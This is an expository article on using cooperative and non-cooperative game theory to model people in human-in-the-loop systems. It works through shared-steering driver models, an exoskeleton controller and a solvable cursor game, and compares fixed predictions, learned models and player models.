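# Modelling the Human as a Player: Cooperative and Non-Cooperative Games in Human-in-the-Loop System Design

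## A person and a machine as two players

In a human-in-the-loop system, the result depends on both a machine and a person who acts on it while it runs. Examples include a driver sharing the steering with an automatic controller and a patient whose wrist moves inside a motorised exoskeleton. Because the person and the machine react to each other, some designers use game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcome depends on more than one decision-maker. They model the person and the machine as two players, each with its own aim.

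Machine-learning researchers also use the term, often for people who label data or correct a model's answers. In manufacturing, the survey *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026) describes a loop in which software recommends an action and the operator makes the final decision. Within control engineering, *Human-in-the-Loop Control and Cyber–Physical–Human Systems* (Samad, 2023) sorts the field into four templates. The person can be part of the plant (whatever the controller acts on), part of the controller, a partner in a "symbiosis" with an automatic controller, or one member of a larger network of people and machines. Shared steering fits most naturally under symbiosis, the template that most of the two-player models come from.

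Control engineering usually starts from a simpler model, in which one controller measures a passive object, compares the measurement with a target and acts to reduce the difference. A thermostat works this way, and it succeeds because installing it does not change how the room responds to heating. An engineer who treats a person the same way measures how the person responds, writes the response as a fixed formula and designs the machine around it.

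The trouble is that the formula changes when the machine does. Engineers have had a precise version of this fact since the 1960s. Mulder, Pool and colleagues (2017), in *Manual control cybernetics*, review the "crossover model", which describes a trained person who watches an unpredictable error on a display and tries to cancel it:

H_p · H_c = (ω_c / jω) · e^(−jωτ)

Here H_p describes how the person turns the error into hand movements of frequency ω, and H_c describes how the machine turns those movements into motion. The delay τ covers the person's reaction time, ω_c is roughly the frequency of the fastest error the person can still correct, and j is the imaginary unit, used to represent timing. The right-hand side keeps the same form across very different machines, so H_p must change to compensate for changes in H_c. If the machine becomes half as sensitive, for example, then on this model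 the person moves the control about twice as far. An H_p measured on the old machine is therefore wrong for the new one.

The crossover model predicts the adjustment, but only for this one narrow task. A driver sees the road ahead as well as the present error, and Mulder and colleagues find no comparably accepted model for tasks with that kind of preview. They also object that the standard models hold the person's response constant over time. This rules out learning and adaptation, even though a person is often kept in the loop only because they can adapt.

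The machine can also react to the person. If a steering controller cancels part of the driver's steering, the driver notices that the car turns too little and turns the wheel further, the controller cancels more, and so on. Each one's steering depends on the other's, so a model of the driver alone is not enough. *Theoretical and Experimental Investigation of Driver Noncooperative-Game Steering Control Behavior* reports a test of this idea in a driving simulator. A game model followed the trend of the drivers' steering during automatic interventions, and did so better than the classic driver model. The test had only six drivers, and the researchers tuned the game model's weights to the drivers' measured steering, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

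### The parts of a game

The steering example comes from *Game Theoretic Modelling of a Human Driver's Steering Interaction* (Na and Cole, 2015), which models a car with active front steering. The system adds its own steering angle to the one the driver sets with the wheel, in this case to avoid collisions.

The **players** are the decision-makers in the model, here the driver and the controller. An **action** is what a player does at a given moment. The driver's action is a steering angle δ₁ and the controller's is a steering angle δ₂. The front wheels respond to both. Other designs combine the two inputs earlier. In *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025), a system for teaching people to drive racing cars, the human's and machine's torques add up on the steering wheel, and drivers feel the machine's torque in their hands. *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover* (2025) uses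 shared torque to return control to the driver gradually.

A **cost** is the number a player tries to make small. (Much of the literature uses payoffs or rewards, which are costs with the sign reversed.) In Na and Cole's car, each player has its own target path. The driver may intend to stay in the lane while the controller has planned a swerve around an obstacle. Each player's cost adds the squared deviations from its own path to the square of its own steering angle, which represents effort, over the stretch of road ahead. Weights set how much each part counts. A driver with a heavy weight on path error and a light one on effort will steer hard against the controller to stay in the lane.

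**Information** is what a player knows when it chooses. The driver sees the road and feels the car move. The controller reads its sensors, which may or may not measure the angle of the driver's wheel. Na and Cole compare a case in which each side calculates as if it steered alone with one in which each side takes the other's steering into account. Each side's cost function is the same in both cases, but the resulting steering differs.

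A **policy** is a rule that turns what a player observes into an action. For example, steering three degrees to the left is an action, while steering one degree to the left for every ten centimetres the car has drifted right is a policy. Much of the difficulty in this subject arises because the designer can write down the controller's policy and choose its cost function, but can only estimate both for the driver.

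### Best responses and equilibria

A **best response** is the action or policy that best meets a player's objective, given what the other player does. If the controller adds two degrees of steering to the left, the driver's best response is the wheel angle that best balances path error against effort, given that addition.

A **Nash equilibrium** is a pair of choices in which each is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by changing only its own choice. The outcome can still be bad. For example, the driver might steer ten degrees left while the controller steers eight degrees right, for a net two degrees left. With suitable cost functions, this is a Nash equilibrium, because whichever player eases off alone lets the car move towards the other's path. *Cooperative and Noncooperative Paradigms for Game-Theoretic Control of Socio-Technical Systems* (Başar, Hayakawa and colleagues,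 2026) describes the same problem in traffic, where drivers who each pick their own best route can produce more congestion than coordinated routing would.

A **Stackelberg equilibrium** is the outcome when one player, the leader, commits first and the other, the follower, best-responds. The leader anticipates this response when choosing. Either side of a shared steering system can lead, as the review *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* (2020) notes. In Na and Cole's model, the leader is a driver who knows the controller well enough to account for its reaction when steering. The driver and controller both steer continuously, so "first" refers more to who anticipates the other than to timing.

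An outcome is **Pareto-optimal** if no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for the other. The steering fight fails this test. If the driver eased off to six degrees left and the controller to four degrees right, the car would still turn two degrees left and both would spend less effort. They can only get there by moving together, which is why a Nash equilibrium can miss it. Usually many outcomes are Pareto-optimal, including some very lopsided ones, so the test narrows the choice without settling it. (Na and Cole use the word more narrowly, for a game in which both players adopt the same path-following goal.)

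Non-cooperative game theory assumes that each player minimises its own cost and that no agreement between the players is binding. Cooperative game theory assumes that the players can make a binding agreement on a joint choice. Engineers also use "cooperative" in several other senses, some of which involve no agreement.

### Games that run over time

So far each player has made a single choice. A real car keeps moving, and what the driver does now changes the situation in which both players choose a moment later. The **state** is the set of numbers that sums up this situation. For Na and Cole's car it consists of the sideways speed, the turning rate, the sideways position, the heading and a running total of the sideways position. From one time step k to the next, the state x changes by the rule

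x(k+1) = A x(k) + B₁ δ₁(k) + B₂ δ₂(k)

The matrix A describes how the car would move if neither player steered, and B₁ and B₂ describe how much each player's steering changes that motion. When time is continuous and a differential equation replaces this rule, the game is called a *differential game*.

When a game runs over time, a small correction now may prevent a large one later, so each player has to judge its choices by their total effect over time. Each player also chooses a policy instead of a single action. Başar and colleagues describe an equilibrium in such a game as a set of policies in which no player can do better on average by changing only its own.

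The equilibrium can depend on what the players observe during the game, even when their costs are the same. With *open-loop* information, a player knows only the starting state and plans the whole sequence of actions from it. With *feedback* information, a player sees the current state and reacts to it. If a gust of wind pushes the car sideways, a feedback policy corrects for it, while an open-loop plan continues unchanged. Na and Cole use open-loop information but reduce its main weakness in a standard way, by applying only the first action of the plan, then measuring the state and planning again.

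Most of these games are too hard to solve exactly. The important exception is the **linear-quadratic game**, in which the state follows a linear rule like the one above and every cost is a sum of squares and products of states and actions. The slope of a quadratic cost is linear, so setting it to zero gives each player's best response as a linear formula. Combining the players' formulas gives a set of matrix equations that a computer can solve quickly, often while the system is running.

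A recent example comes from Hafs, Farr and colleagues (2026), in *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, who built a controller for a wrist exoskeleton. The state ξ is the deviation from a planned movement. The robot's command u_r and the human's command u_h push on it in the same way:

dξ/dt = A ξ + B (u_r + u_h) + c

The term c comes from the planned movement itself. Leaving aside a penalty on the final error, the modelled human minimises

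½ ∫ (ξᵀ Q_h ξ + u_hᵀ R_h u_h) dt

As in the car, the human trades tracking error, weighted by Q_h, against effort, weighted by R_h. The robot's cost function has the same two terms with its own weights, plus a third for the human's effort. An adjustable parameter lets the designer shift the emphasis from reducing the robot's effort to reducing the human's. At equilibrium, each player's policy is a planned push plus a correction proportional to the current deviation. In experiments with 30 participants, people adapted to the robot and behaved differently when the parameter was changed, which a fixed model of the person would have missed.

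Hafs and colleagues' linear rule is a good approximation only while the wrist stays close to the planned movement. Na and Cole assume that the car travels at constant speed and turns gently enough for linear equations to apply, which may not hold in an emergency swerve. They also assume that the driver knows exactly how the car will respond, which they defend mainly for experts and for drivers with long training on the vehicle.

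### The cursor game

Even a game with a simplified car is too complex to solve by hand. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden designed one that can be solved by hand and had people play it online (*Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, 2023). Each player controls one number, and the players' costs depend only on the current values of the two numbers, so there is no state to track.

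The person moves a cursor across a browser window. The cursor's position is h, from −1 at the left edge to +1 at the right. A rectangle on the screen shows the person's current cost, and the person is told to keep it as small as possible. The rectangle's height follows the square root of the cost, which makes small differences easier to see when the cost is low. The machine picks a second number, m, which the person never sees. The machine observes h and has the formula for its own cost. Before each trial, the software decides at random whether to swap left and right, so that nobody can memorise a good position.

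The two costs are

c_H = h²/2 + 7m²/30 − hm/3 + 2h/15 − 22m/75 + 12/125

c_M = m²/2 + h² − hm

The fractions look strange because Chasnov and colleagues first chose where the different kinds of equilibrium should lie, far enough apart to distinguish, and then calculated the coefficients that put them there.

Start with the person's best response. Hold m fixed, and c_H is a parabola in h with slope

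∂c_H/∂h = h − m/3 + 2/15

The second derivative is 1, so the parabola opens upwards and its lowest point is where the slope is zero:

h = m/3 − 2/15

The person does not need to know any of this. As long as m holds still, nudging the cursor and watching the rectangle is enough to find the bottom. (The display is part of the game, though. In a similar experiment, *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (2024), people's choices shifted when the screen showed the cost at many points instead of only the current one.)

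The machine's best response is easier. The slope of c_M in m is m − h and the second derivative is again 1, so the machine does best by copying the cursor:

m = h

If the person could set both numbers, they would choose the point where the slope of c_H with respect to m is also zero, which means 7m/15 − h/3 − 22/75 = 0. Substituting h = m/3 − 2/15 gives 16m/45 = 56/225, so the person would choose m = 0.7 and h = 0.1. For the machine, the extra condition is 2h − m = 0. Together with m = h, that gives h = 0 and m = 0.

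Some rearranging shows where the conflict lies. The same two costs are

c_H = ½(h − m/3 + 2/15)² + (8/45)(m − 0.7)²

c_M = ½(m − h)² + ½h²

Each player can bring the first term of its own cost to zero by playing its best response, but the other player controls the second term. That term adds to the person's cost whenever the machine's number differs from 0.7, and to the machine's cost whenever the cursor is away from the centre.

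| Point (h, m) | Human's cost c_H | Machine's cost c_M |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.7), best for the human | 0 | 0.185 |
| (0, 0), best for the machine | 0.096 | 0 |
| (1, −1), bad for both | 1.589 | 2.5 |

Chasnov and colleagues describe the two costs as "neither aligned nor opposed". No single point is best for both players, but moving from (1, −1) to (0, 0) helps both.

Neither player's lowest-cost point is a Nash equilibrium. At the person's, (0.1, 0.7), the machine can cut its own cost from 0.185 to 0.005 by lowering m to 0.1. At the machine's, (0, 0), the person can cut the human cost from 0.096 to about 0.087 by moving the cursor to −2/15.

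## Deciding whether the human has to be a player

Many designs work without a game model of the person. A designer can ignore the person, treat them as a disturbance, predict their behaviour with a fixed model, or treat them as a player. Each option requires more knowledge about the person than the one before, and usually more computation.

The cursor game illustrates the differences. Suppose the machine must keep a single number m fixed for a whole trial, so the designer has to choose m in advance.

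### Doing without a game

A designer who ignores the person needs to know only the machine's own task. The machine's cost is lowest at h = 0 and m = 0, so the machine holds m = 0. The person then moves the cursor to their best response, h = −2/15, and the machine's cost is 0.018 instead of zero.

Na and Cole point to several collision-avoidance controllers that work this way, calculating their steering from a planned path and the car's measured motion, with no term for the driver. The calculation is a single optimisation, and for a linear car model at constant speed, engineers can do most of it in advance. Because the controller keeps measuring the car's motion, it also corrects for the driver's steering after the fact, much as it would for a bump in the road. But if the driver wants to follow a different path, they may steer again in response to the correction, and the controller's calculation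 doesn't account for that response.

A common patch is to mix the two inputs:

u = λ u_h + (1 − λ) u_c

Here u_h is the person's input, u_c is the controller's, and λ is a share between 0 and 1. *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* describes several rules for setting λ. Under one rule, the person has control in safe situations, the machine takes over in dangerous ones, and a preset formula sets λ in between. This rule requires a definition of danger and the person's current input, but still no prediction of what the person will do next.

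Treating the person as a disturbance means modelling a driver, for example, in the same way as a gust of wind. The designer has to know roughly how large the person's inputs are. If the problem is linear-quadratic and the disturbance is unpredictable noise that averages zero, the best controller is the one the designer would have built with no disturbance, a result control theorists call certainty equivalence. In that case, modelling the person improves the designer's forecast of the machine's performance but does not change the design.

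A more cautious designer plans for the worst disturbance within some limit. Mathematically this is a game of pure conflict, but the designer has invented the opponent and needs no data about real people beyond the limit. Na and Cole describe a method of this kind by Ma and Peng, who wanted to find the worst performance of a vehicle controlled simultaneously by a driver and a stability controller. Their modelled driver tries to obstruct the controller. This is a poor description of a clumsy driver but a sensible way to test a vehicle, since one that stays upright against a driver trying to roll it over should also stay upright with a clumsy one.

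The cursor game shows how pessimistic the method can be. For any m, the most harmful place for the cursor is one of the two edges, where the machine's cost is m²/2 + |m| + 1. The cautious choice is therefore m = 0 again, which guarantees that the machine's cost never exceeds 1. Against a person who is minimising the human cost, the machine's cost is 0.018, less than a fiftieth of that limit. The pessimism does no harm here, because the machine ends up with the same number. In a car, it can mean a controller that gives up everyday performance to guard against steering that nobody does. Lin and Tian (2025), in *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving*, make a related complaint that robust controllers, which are built to tolerate uncertainty, can lack the agility that fast-changing traffic requires.

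A fixed prediction uses data about real people. For steering, the usual form is

u_h = H(r_h, x)

where r_h is the path the driver wants, x is the state of the car, and H is a rule that the designer has fitted to measurements or taken from the literature. Substituting this formula into the equations of the car leaves one larger machine with no separate decision-maker in it. Ordinary control theory can then test its stability and find the best controller. The method does require the driver's desired path, and *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* notes that the most popular driver models treat that path as exactly known, which in practice it often isn't.

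Such models can be very accurate within their range. In *Identification and validation of a driver steering control model*, Nash and Cole (2019) fitted a model with no second player to data from five people in a driving simulator. The model includes the delays and noise in human senses, and it accounted for 98% of the variance in steering when they refitted its parameters for each trial.

In the cursor game, a designer who relies on a fixed prediction of the person's action overestimates how much the machine's cost will fall. While the machine holds m = 0, the cursor settles at −2/15 in every trial, and the designer concludes that this is where people put it. The machine does best by copying the cursor, so the designer sets m = −2/15 and expects the machine's cost to halve, from 0.018 to 0.009. But changing m also shifts the minimum of the person's cost. The person moves to h = −8/45, or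 about −0.178, and the machine's cost falls only to 0.017, so almost nine-tenths of the expected reduction is lost.

### When a fixed prediction stops working

The designer needs to treat the person as a player if the person's rule of behaviour changes when the machine's rule changes, and then needs some account of how it changes. Otherwise a fixed prediction is enough, however complicated the person's motives may be.

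A person can change their action while following the same rule, as a driver may when turning the wheel further on a sharper bend. Likewise, the designer in the cursor game could correct the prediction by trying several values of m and fitting the line h = m/3 − 2/15, which is correct for every machine that keeps its number fixed.

It fails for a machine that reacts. Suppose the machine now copies the cursor at every moment, so that m = h. The fitted line is consistent with copying only at h = −0.2, so the designer expects to find the cursor there. But a person who nudges the cursor now moves both numbers at once, and the cost on the screen follows

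c_H = 0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096

This is lowest at h = +0.2. Although the designer fitted the line to perfect data, it puts the cursor on the wrong side of the screen. The person's cost function hasn't changed, and the person needn't know that there is a machine.

A player model avoids this problem by holding the person's cost function fixed instead of the rule, and deriving a new rule for each new machine. To do this, the designer must know the person's cost function, what the person knows about the machine, and how well the person optimises. The derived rule will be wrong if the designer is mistaken about any of these, or if the cost function itself changes, for example because a driver comes to distrust the controller and cares more about keeping a firm grip on the wheel.

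The computation is also harder, because each player's best action depends on the other's. For a linear-quadratic game, it still means solving matrix equations. Games with more realistic motion take longer to solve. *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections* (Khakpour, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that solving the game for a typical encounter between drivers took 2.1 seconds. That is fast enough for a traffic simulator, but far too slow for a steering controller that has to recalculate many times a second.

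A designer can test this directly by fitting a predictor to people using one controller, giving the same people a different controller, and checking whether the predictions get worse. If they do, a game is one of several remedies. The crossover model is another, but it covers only one narrow task. The issue doesn't arise during some machines' interventions because they end before the driver can react, although an intervention may still affect how the driver behaves before the next one.

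### A driver and a controller with different plans

Na and Cole's car shows what the choice means in a real design problem. Written out in full, the driver's cost is

J₁ = Σ [ q_y Δy² + q_int Δy_int² + q_ψ Δψ² + p₁ δ₁² ]

The sum runs over the next two seconds in steps of a hundredth of a second. Δy is the sideways distance between the car and the driver's path, Δy_int is the running total of that distance, Δψ is the error in heading, and δ₁ is the driver's steering angle. The q's are the weights on path error and p₁ is the weight on effort. The controller's cost has the same form.

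Na and Cole combine the two costs in four paradigms, which differ in what each side considers when calculating its steering.

| Paradigm | Driver takes into account | Controller takes into account | Car's path when both weight path error equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | Own path only | Own path only | Straight ahead |
| Nash | The controller's steering | The driver's steering | Straight ahead |
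| Stackelberg | How the controller will respond | The driver's steering | Nearer the controller's path |
| Pareto | The controller's steering and path errors | The driver's steering and path errors | Straight ahead, with no steering |

In the decentralised paradigm the person is not a player at all. Minimising J₁ gives a steering rule of the form

δ₁ = K₁ · (x, R₁)

where R₁ is the driver's target path and K₁ is a list of constants. Those constants depend on the car and on the driver's own weights. In the Nash paradigm the rule becomes

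δ₁ = K₁ᴺᵃˢʰ · (x, R₁, R₂)

The Nash driver also responds to the controller's target path, R₂, and the constants in the driver's rule also depend on the controller's weights. If an engineer retunes the controller, the Nash driver's rule therefore changes, while the decentralised driver's stays the same. The algebra expresses the same test as the cursor game.

It also shows how much the Nash driver has to know, including a path that exists only in a computer, where the driver can't see it. When discussing the Pareto version, Na and Cole suggest that forces on the steering wheel could convey this path.

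For their simulations, Na and Cole imagined a pedestrian running into the road in front of a car travelling at 20 metres per second. The controller starts a lane change to the left, and the driver swerves to the right. They cite a simulator experiment in which real drivers steered against an automatic intervention in a similar way. They kept the controller's weights fixed and varied only the driver's weights on path error.

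With equal weights, the two sets of steering inputs cancel in the decentralised and Nash paradigms, and the car goes straight on. The Nash players steer more for the same result, because each adds steering to offset the other's. The chart of steering angles needs a scale of 75 degrees in each direction for the decentralised paradigm and 150 degrees for Nash, but only 5 degrees for Pareto. In the Pareto paradigm, each side counts both path errors, so neither gains by steering against the other.

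In the Stackelberg game with equal weights, the car ends up closer to the controller's path even though the driver leads. A likely reason is that the driver knows the controller will offset part of any extra steering, and so gives up some accuracy to save effort.

In every paradigm, the car moves towards the driver's path as the driver's weight on sideways error rises to five times the controller's. Adding a weight on the running total of the error brings the car onto that path or very near it, because even a small constant error then builds up a large penalty if it lasts. A driver with no weight on path error does nothing in the decentralised paradigm, but in the Pareto paradigm steers as much as the controller and in the same direction, because the driver now tries to reduce the controller's path error too.

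In all four versions, neither player's cost function includes a term for hitting anything. With equal weights, the compromise between the two target paths fails to avoid the pedestrian straight ahead, even though each path avoids the pedestrian on its own. This may correctly predict what happens when two players' steering cancels out, but it would be a disaster as a design for a cooperative controller. A designer who wants the players to agree has to make sure that the average of two safe plans is also safe, or else rule out averaging them.

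### Six drivers in a simulator

Computer simulations can show that the paradigms differ, but not which of them describes people. To find out, Na and Cole tested six drivers in a fixed-base simulator, whose cab doesn't move, in *Theoretical and Experimental Investigation of Driver Noncooperative-Game Steering Control Behavior* (2021). The results favoured the Nash model over the classic one.

A year later the result looked more mixed. *Experimental Evaluation of a Game-Theoretic Human Driver Steering Control Model* (Na and Cole, 2022) again compared the fitting errors of a Nash model and a conventional one, this time for six drivers. The Nash model fit significantly better for three of them, with no significant difference between the models for the other three.

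So the game was worth its extra complexity for three of the six drivers. The other three may still have taken the controller into account, because the two models may predict similar steering for some drivers, or the measurements may have been too noisy to tell the models apart. Six drivers are also too few to estimate precisely what share of all drivers behave like players. With three out of six, a standard 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 12% to 88%.

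In Na and Cole's original formulation, the game model's better fit need not come from having more parameters to adjust. The Nash driver has the same personal weights as the conventional driver, and the model adds the controller's weights and target path, which the experimenters know because they built the controller. A more serious worry is that a fitting error measures how well a model reproduces the data used to tune it, which can overstate the model's accuracy. Results from Nash and Cole's sensory model suggest roughly by how much. When one fixed set of parameters replaced a new set for each trial, the variance the model explained fell from 98% to 93%, so the unexplained part more than tripled.

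It is also not entirely clear what the good fits are evidence for. In *Two Nash-equilibrium-based steering control models for representing a driver's interaction*, Na, Cole and Li (2021) built two driver models that both rest on a Nash equilibrium but make different assumptions about how drivers steer. Both models fitted six drivers' responses to automatic lane changes equally well, so the data gave no basis for choosing between the assumptions. Both fitted less well for two drivers who overshot and oscillated, and Na and colleagues improved the fit by adding a model of the arm's muscles and reflexes. Steering traces therefore partly reflect the mechanics of the arm rather than strategy, and fitting a model that omits the arm may distort its strategic weights.

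Researchers have kept adding to the Nash driver. *A game-theoretic driver steering model with individual risk perception field generation* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025), for example, includes each driver's own perception of risk. This may well make the model more realistic, but it also gives the model more ways to match a recording, so each addition makes it more important to test on fresh data.

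Khakpour and colleagues ran a test of that kind on a different problem. They modelled encounters between human drivers at four intersections in Washington, D.C., as games, with ten adjustable parameters per vehicle. The average position error was 1.00 metre on the 819 vehicles used for fitting but 7.42 metres on 96 held-back vehicles, for which the model was given only the route, so the fitting error alone would have made the model look much more accurate than it was.

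They also compared the game with two variants of the same model that changed only how the drivers were connected. In one, each driver planned independently, and in the other, all the drivers cooperated. The comparison nearly isolates how much it helps to treat people as self-interested players. In ten-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a model on nine-tenths of the data and tests it on the rest, the game's error was 0.33 metres lower than the independent variant's and 0.32 metres lower than the cooperative one's. Both differences are statistically significant but small beside an error of about seven metres. The result supports the idea that drivers respond to one another. But a driver at an intersection is responding to other people, and may respond quite differently to an automatic controller on the same steering wheel.

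### Learning the driver from data

If strategic coupling adds only a little accuracy, a designer might prefer to skip the theory and learn the driver's behaviour from recordings. The simplest method is behaviour cloning. Engineers collect many pairs of a situation s and the action a that a human driver took in it, and train a neural network π with adjustable parameters θ to minimise the average mismatch:

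L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ( π_θ(sᵢ), aᵢ )

For steering, the mismatch ℓ is typically the squared difference between the network's steering angle and the driver's. The designer doesn't have to guess the driver's cost function or decide how rational the driver is.

Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) survey such methods in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* and make a good case for the ones that model a single driver and treat everyone else as part of the surroundings. These take less computation to run and are simpler to train than models of several interacting drivers. A network trained on observable history also works from the same information as a real automated car, which has no access to other drivers' intentions or plans. By contrast, Na and Cole's Nash driver cannot calculate a steering angle without the controller's hidden target path.

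But every recorded action came from a driver who was using a particular machine. Suppose engineers train a network on drivers whose cars left their steering alone, and then use it to design a controller that cancels half of the driver's steering. Real drivers would learn to expect the cancellation and turn the wheel further. The network may turn the wheel further once the car drifts off course, because its training data includes cars off course, but the data includes no drivers who have learned to expect the cancellation. More recordings of the old cars would not help, because they would not include such drivers either.

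Ordinary accuracy scores can hide the problem. In an *open-loop* test, engineers give the network a recorded situation and compare its predicted path with what the driver did next. In a *closed-loop* test, the network's actions change the situation it has to respond to next. (These terms have a different meaning from open-loop and feedback information in a game.) A network can do well on the first test and badly on the second. Rahmani and colleagues list this gap among the requirements that earlier surveys had not fully addressed, along with "counterfactual validity under intervention", meaning whether a model's answers remain correct when someone changes the system.

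This argument applies only to training on one controller. If engineers record people with many different controllers and give the network each controller's settings as an input, the network can learn how the driver's rule changes with the machine. It then effectively models a best response, and it may capture habits that no quadratic cost would. But someone has to build all those controllers and have people drive with them, and the network's predictions are still guesses for any design far from the ones tested. A player model can at least give a prediction for a controller that nobody has driven. Rahmani and colleagues also cover learned models of several drivers at once, including some that use game theory, so a designer doesn't have to choose between learning and game theory.

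Direct comparisons are still rare. Khakpour and colleagues compared their game with a learned model that infers a driver's cost function from recordings but treats the other vehicles as given. In cross-validation, the game was more accurate by 0.93 metres. It was only 0.33 metres more accurate than its independent variant, so much of the 0.93-metre advantage probably comes from other differences between the models. Khakpour and colleagues did not test the large neural networks that perform best on the public benchmarks.

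Khakpour and colleagues did find that a fitted game can also fail outside the data it was fitted to. When they simulated conflicts tighter than any in the recordings, 43% ended in a collision. Two of the weights that matter in such conflicts, one for avoiding predicted conflicts and one for steering effort, had too little effect in ordinary traffic to be estimated from the recordings. They eliminated the collisions by choosing those weights to meet safety and comfort targets and by making the penalty for contact much steeper.

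## Choosing between a cooperative and a non-cooperative formulation

A designer who models the person as a player must also choose the kind of game. Textbooks divide games into cooperative and non-cooperative, but game theorists, control engineers and researchers who work on AI assistants mean different things by "cooperative".

### What "cooperative" means

In game theory, "cooperative" means only that the players can make a binding agreement. Two companies in a bitter lawsuit play a cooperative game if a court will enforce their settlement. As Başar and colleagues explain, the two branches also define stability differently. A non-cooperative outcome is stable if it is a Nash equilibrium, while a cooperative outcome is stable if no group of players could do better by leaving and acting on its own. With only two players, this means that each gets at least what it could get alone and that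 neither could gain without the other losing.

Control engineers usually mean a formula. Franceschi, Beschi and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling and analysis of pHRI with Differential Game Theory*, model a person and a robot arm that move together towards a target. In their cooperative version, both players minimise

J = α J_h + (1 − α) J_r

Here J_h is the human's cost, J_r is the robot's, and α is the authority weight, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the human's cost counts. A single cost function covers both players' inputs, so the game becomes an ordinary control problem with a Pareto-optimal solution. The formula assumes that the players have agreed to work together. Franceschi and colleagues note that cooperative solutions are typically better "if both players agree to cooperate". In one set of their simulations, the cooperative controller lowered the human's cost only when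 α was above 0.6, so a person with a lower α might have good reason to refuse.

In work on AI assistants, "cooperative" usually means that the assistant and its user receive the same payoff, even if the assistant doesn't know at first what the user wants. Formally, this common-payoff game is non-cooperative, because each player chooses alone. The players can therefore fail to coordinate, just as two people who both want to get past each other in a narrow corridor can step to the same side.

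Some papers do not state which meaning of "cooperative" applies. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026), for example, defines a "cooperative running cost" for a human and a robot but also gives each a performance index and a set of policies to choose from.

Mixing up these meanings can mislead a designer, as the cursor game shows. Suppose the designer minimises c_H + c_M over h and m. The minimum is at h ≈ 0.075 and m ≈ 0.268, where the person's cost is 0.040 and the machine's is 0.021. Since this is the cooperative solution, the designer fixes m at 0.268 and expects people to leave the cursor at 0.075.

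They won't. The person's best response to m = 0.268 is

h = 0.268/3 − 2/15 ≈ −0.044

Moving there cuts the person's cost from 0.040 to 0.033 and raises the machine's from 0.021 to 0.050, nearly three times the 0.018 the machine would have incurred if the designer had ignored the person and held m at 0.

Whether the cursor stays at 0.075 depends on what "cooperative" means here. If a binding agreement fixes both numbers, the person has to stay. If the person wants to minimise the sum c_H + c_M, they stay because every other position makes it larger, and the point is a Nash equilibrium of a common-payoff game. But if the weighted sum exists only in the designer's software, it gives the person no reason to stay.

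### Agreements that nobody enforces

If nobody can enforce an agreement, the players need another reason to keep it. In 1953 John Nash proposed looking for that reason in the negotiation itself. The theorist lists the moves open to each player, such as making an offer, accepting it or walking away, and then checks whether selfish players would reach the agreement. Serrano (2020) surveys the research that followed, known as the Nash program. For most of the main cooperative solutions, theorists have found negotiating rules that lead to them.

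In one game that Serrano describes, by Britz and colleagues, one player at a time makes a proposal, and the talks may break down permanently. As the chance of a breakdown shrinks to zero, the equilibrium approaches a weighted version of the bargaining solution that Nash derived earlier from abstract principles. A designer who models an agreement between a person and a machine should therefore be able to say who proposes it, how the other side can refuse, and what happens after a refusal.

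A similar approach can repair the failed agreement in the cursor game. Suppose the machine holds m = 0.268 only while the cursor is within 0.01 of 0.075, and copies the cursor everywhere else. A person who stays in that range has a cost of about 0.04. If they leave, the machine copies them, and the lowest cost they can reach is 0.08, at h = 0.2. Nothing binds the person to the agreement, but they stay because leaving would roughly double their cost. The machine also keeps to the agreement because the designer has programmed it to.

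The machine's cost at the agreed point is slightly higher than the 0.020 it would have with the cursor at 0.2, so a designer who cared only about the machine's task would propose a slightly different point. A more serious problem is that the person may never find the agreed point. Someone who nudges the cursor and watches the rectangle will probably settle at 0.2, where every small movement raises the cost, so somebody has to tell them about the better position.

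Serrano also points out that theorists often allow binding agreements inside non-cooperative games, which makes the two branches harder to tell apart. A designer can often model the same situation either way. The non-cooperative version takes more work, but it forces the designer to explain why each side would keep an agreement.

### Five questions for the designer

A designer can choose a formulation by answering these questions in order.

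1. Are the goals shared, partly shared or opposed? If both players rank all the outcomes in the same way, a common-payoff game fits. If whatever helps one hurts the other, they have nothing to agree on, and the worst-case methods for pure conflict apply. Most shared control lies in between. There the designer should look for a pair of actions that both players prefer to what they get by acting separately. If no such pair exists, a cooperative formulation has nothing to offer both of them.

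2. Can anything hold either side to an agreement? Software can hold the machine to one, but very little can hold a driver with both hands on the wheel. People can sometimes bind themselves in advance, as when a surgeon sets a boundary that a robot will not let the instrument cross. If something binds both sides, the designer can minimise a weighted sum. If only the machine can commit, the designer should treat it as a leader and the person as a follower who best-responds.

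3. Can the two communicate? A message binds nobody, but it can point the person to a good equilibrium that they would not find alone, like the agreed position in the cursor game. Without any way to send one, the designer should count only on outcomes that people can find by trial and error.

4. Who can override whom? A player with the power to override can always fall back on acting alone, so an agreement that gives that player less will not last. Game theorists call the result of having no agreement the disagreement point. If drivers can switch off a lane-keeping system, it has to leave them better off than driving without it. An emergency brake that overrules the driver reverses the positions, and the driver has to plan around the brake.

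5. Does the person know what the machine is trying to do? Calculating a Nash equilibrium requires both cost functions. A person who doesn't know the machine's cost function may still reach the equilibrium by repeated small adjustments, given enough practice. In a one-off emergency they have no time for that, and a model of a driver who steers as if alone may predict better.

A non-cooperative game seems to suit Na and Cole's car-and-pedestrian scenario, because the driver and the controller share only some of their goals. The designer can bind the controller but not the driver, who gets no messages and can't see the controller's path. The Pareto paradigm is therefore a poor way to predict what a startled driver will do.

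### What each player counts as a cost

"Partly shared" can describe many different relationships. *A Framework to Describe, Analyze and Generate Interactive Motor Behaviors* (Jarrassé, Charalambous and Burdet, 2012) classifies them by what each player's cost function contains. It starts from evidence that a person moving alone tries to keep both error and effort small, then considers whose error and effort each partner takes into account.

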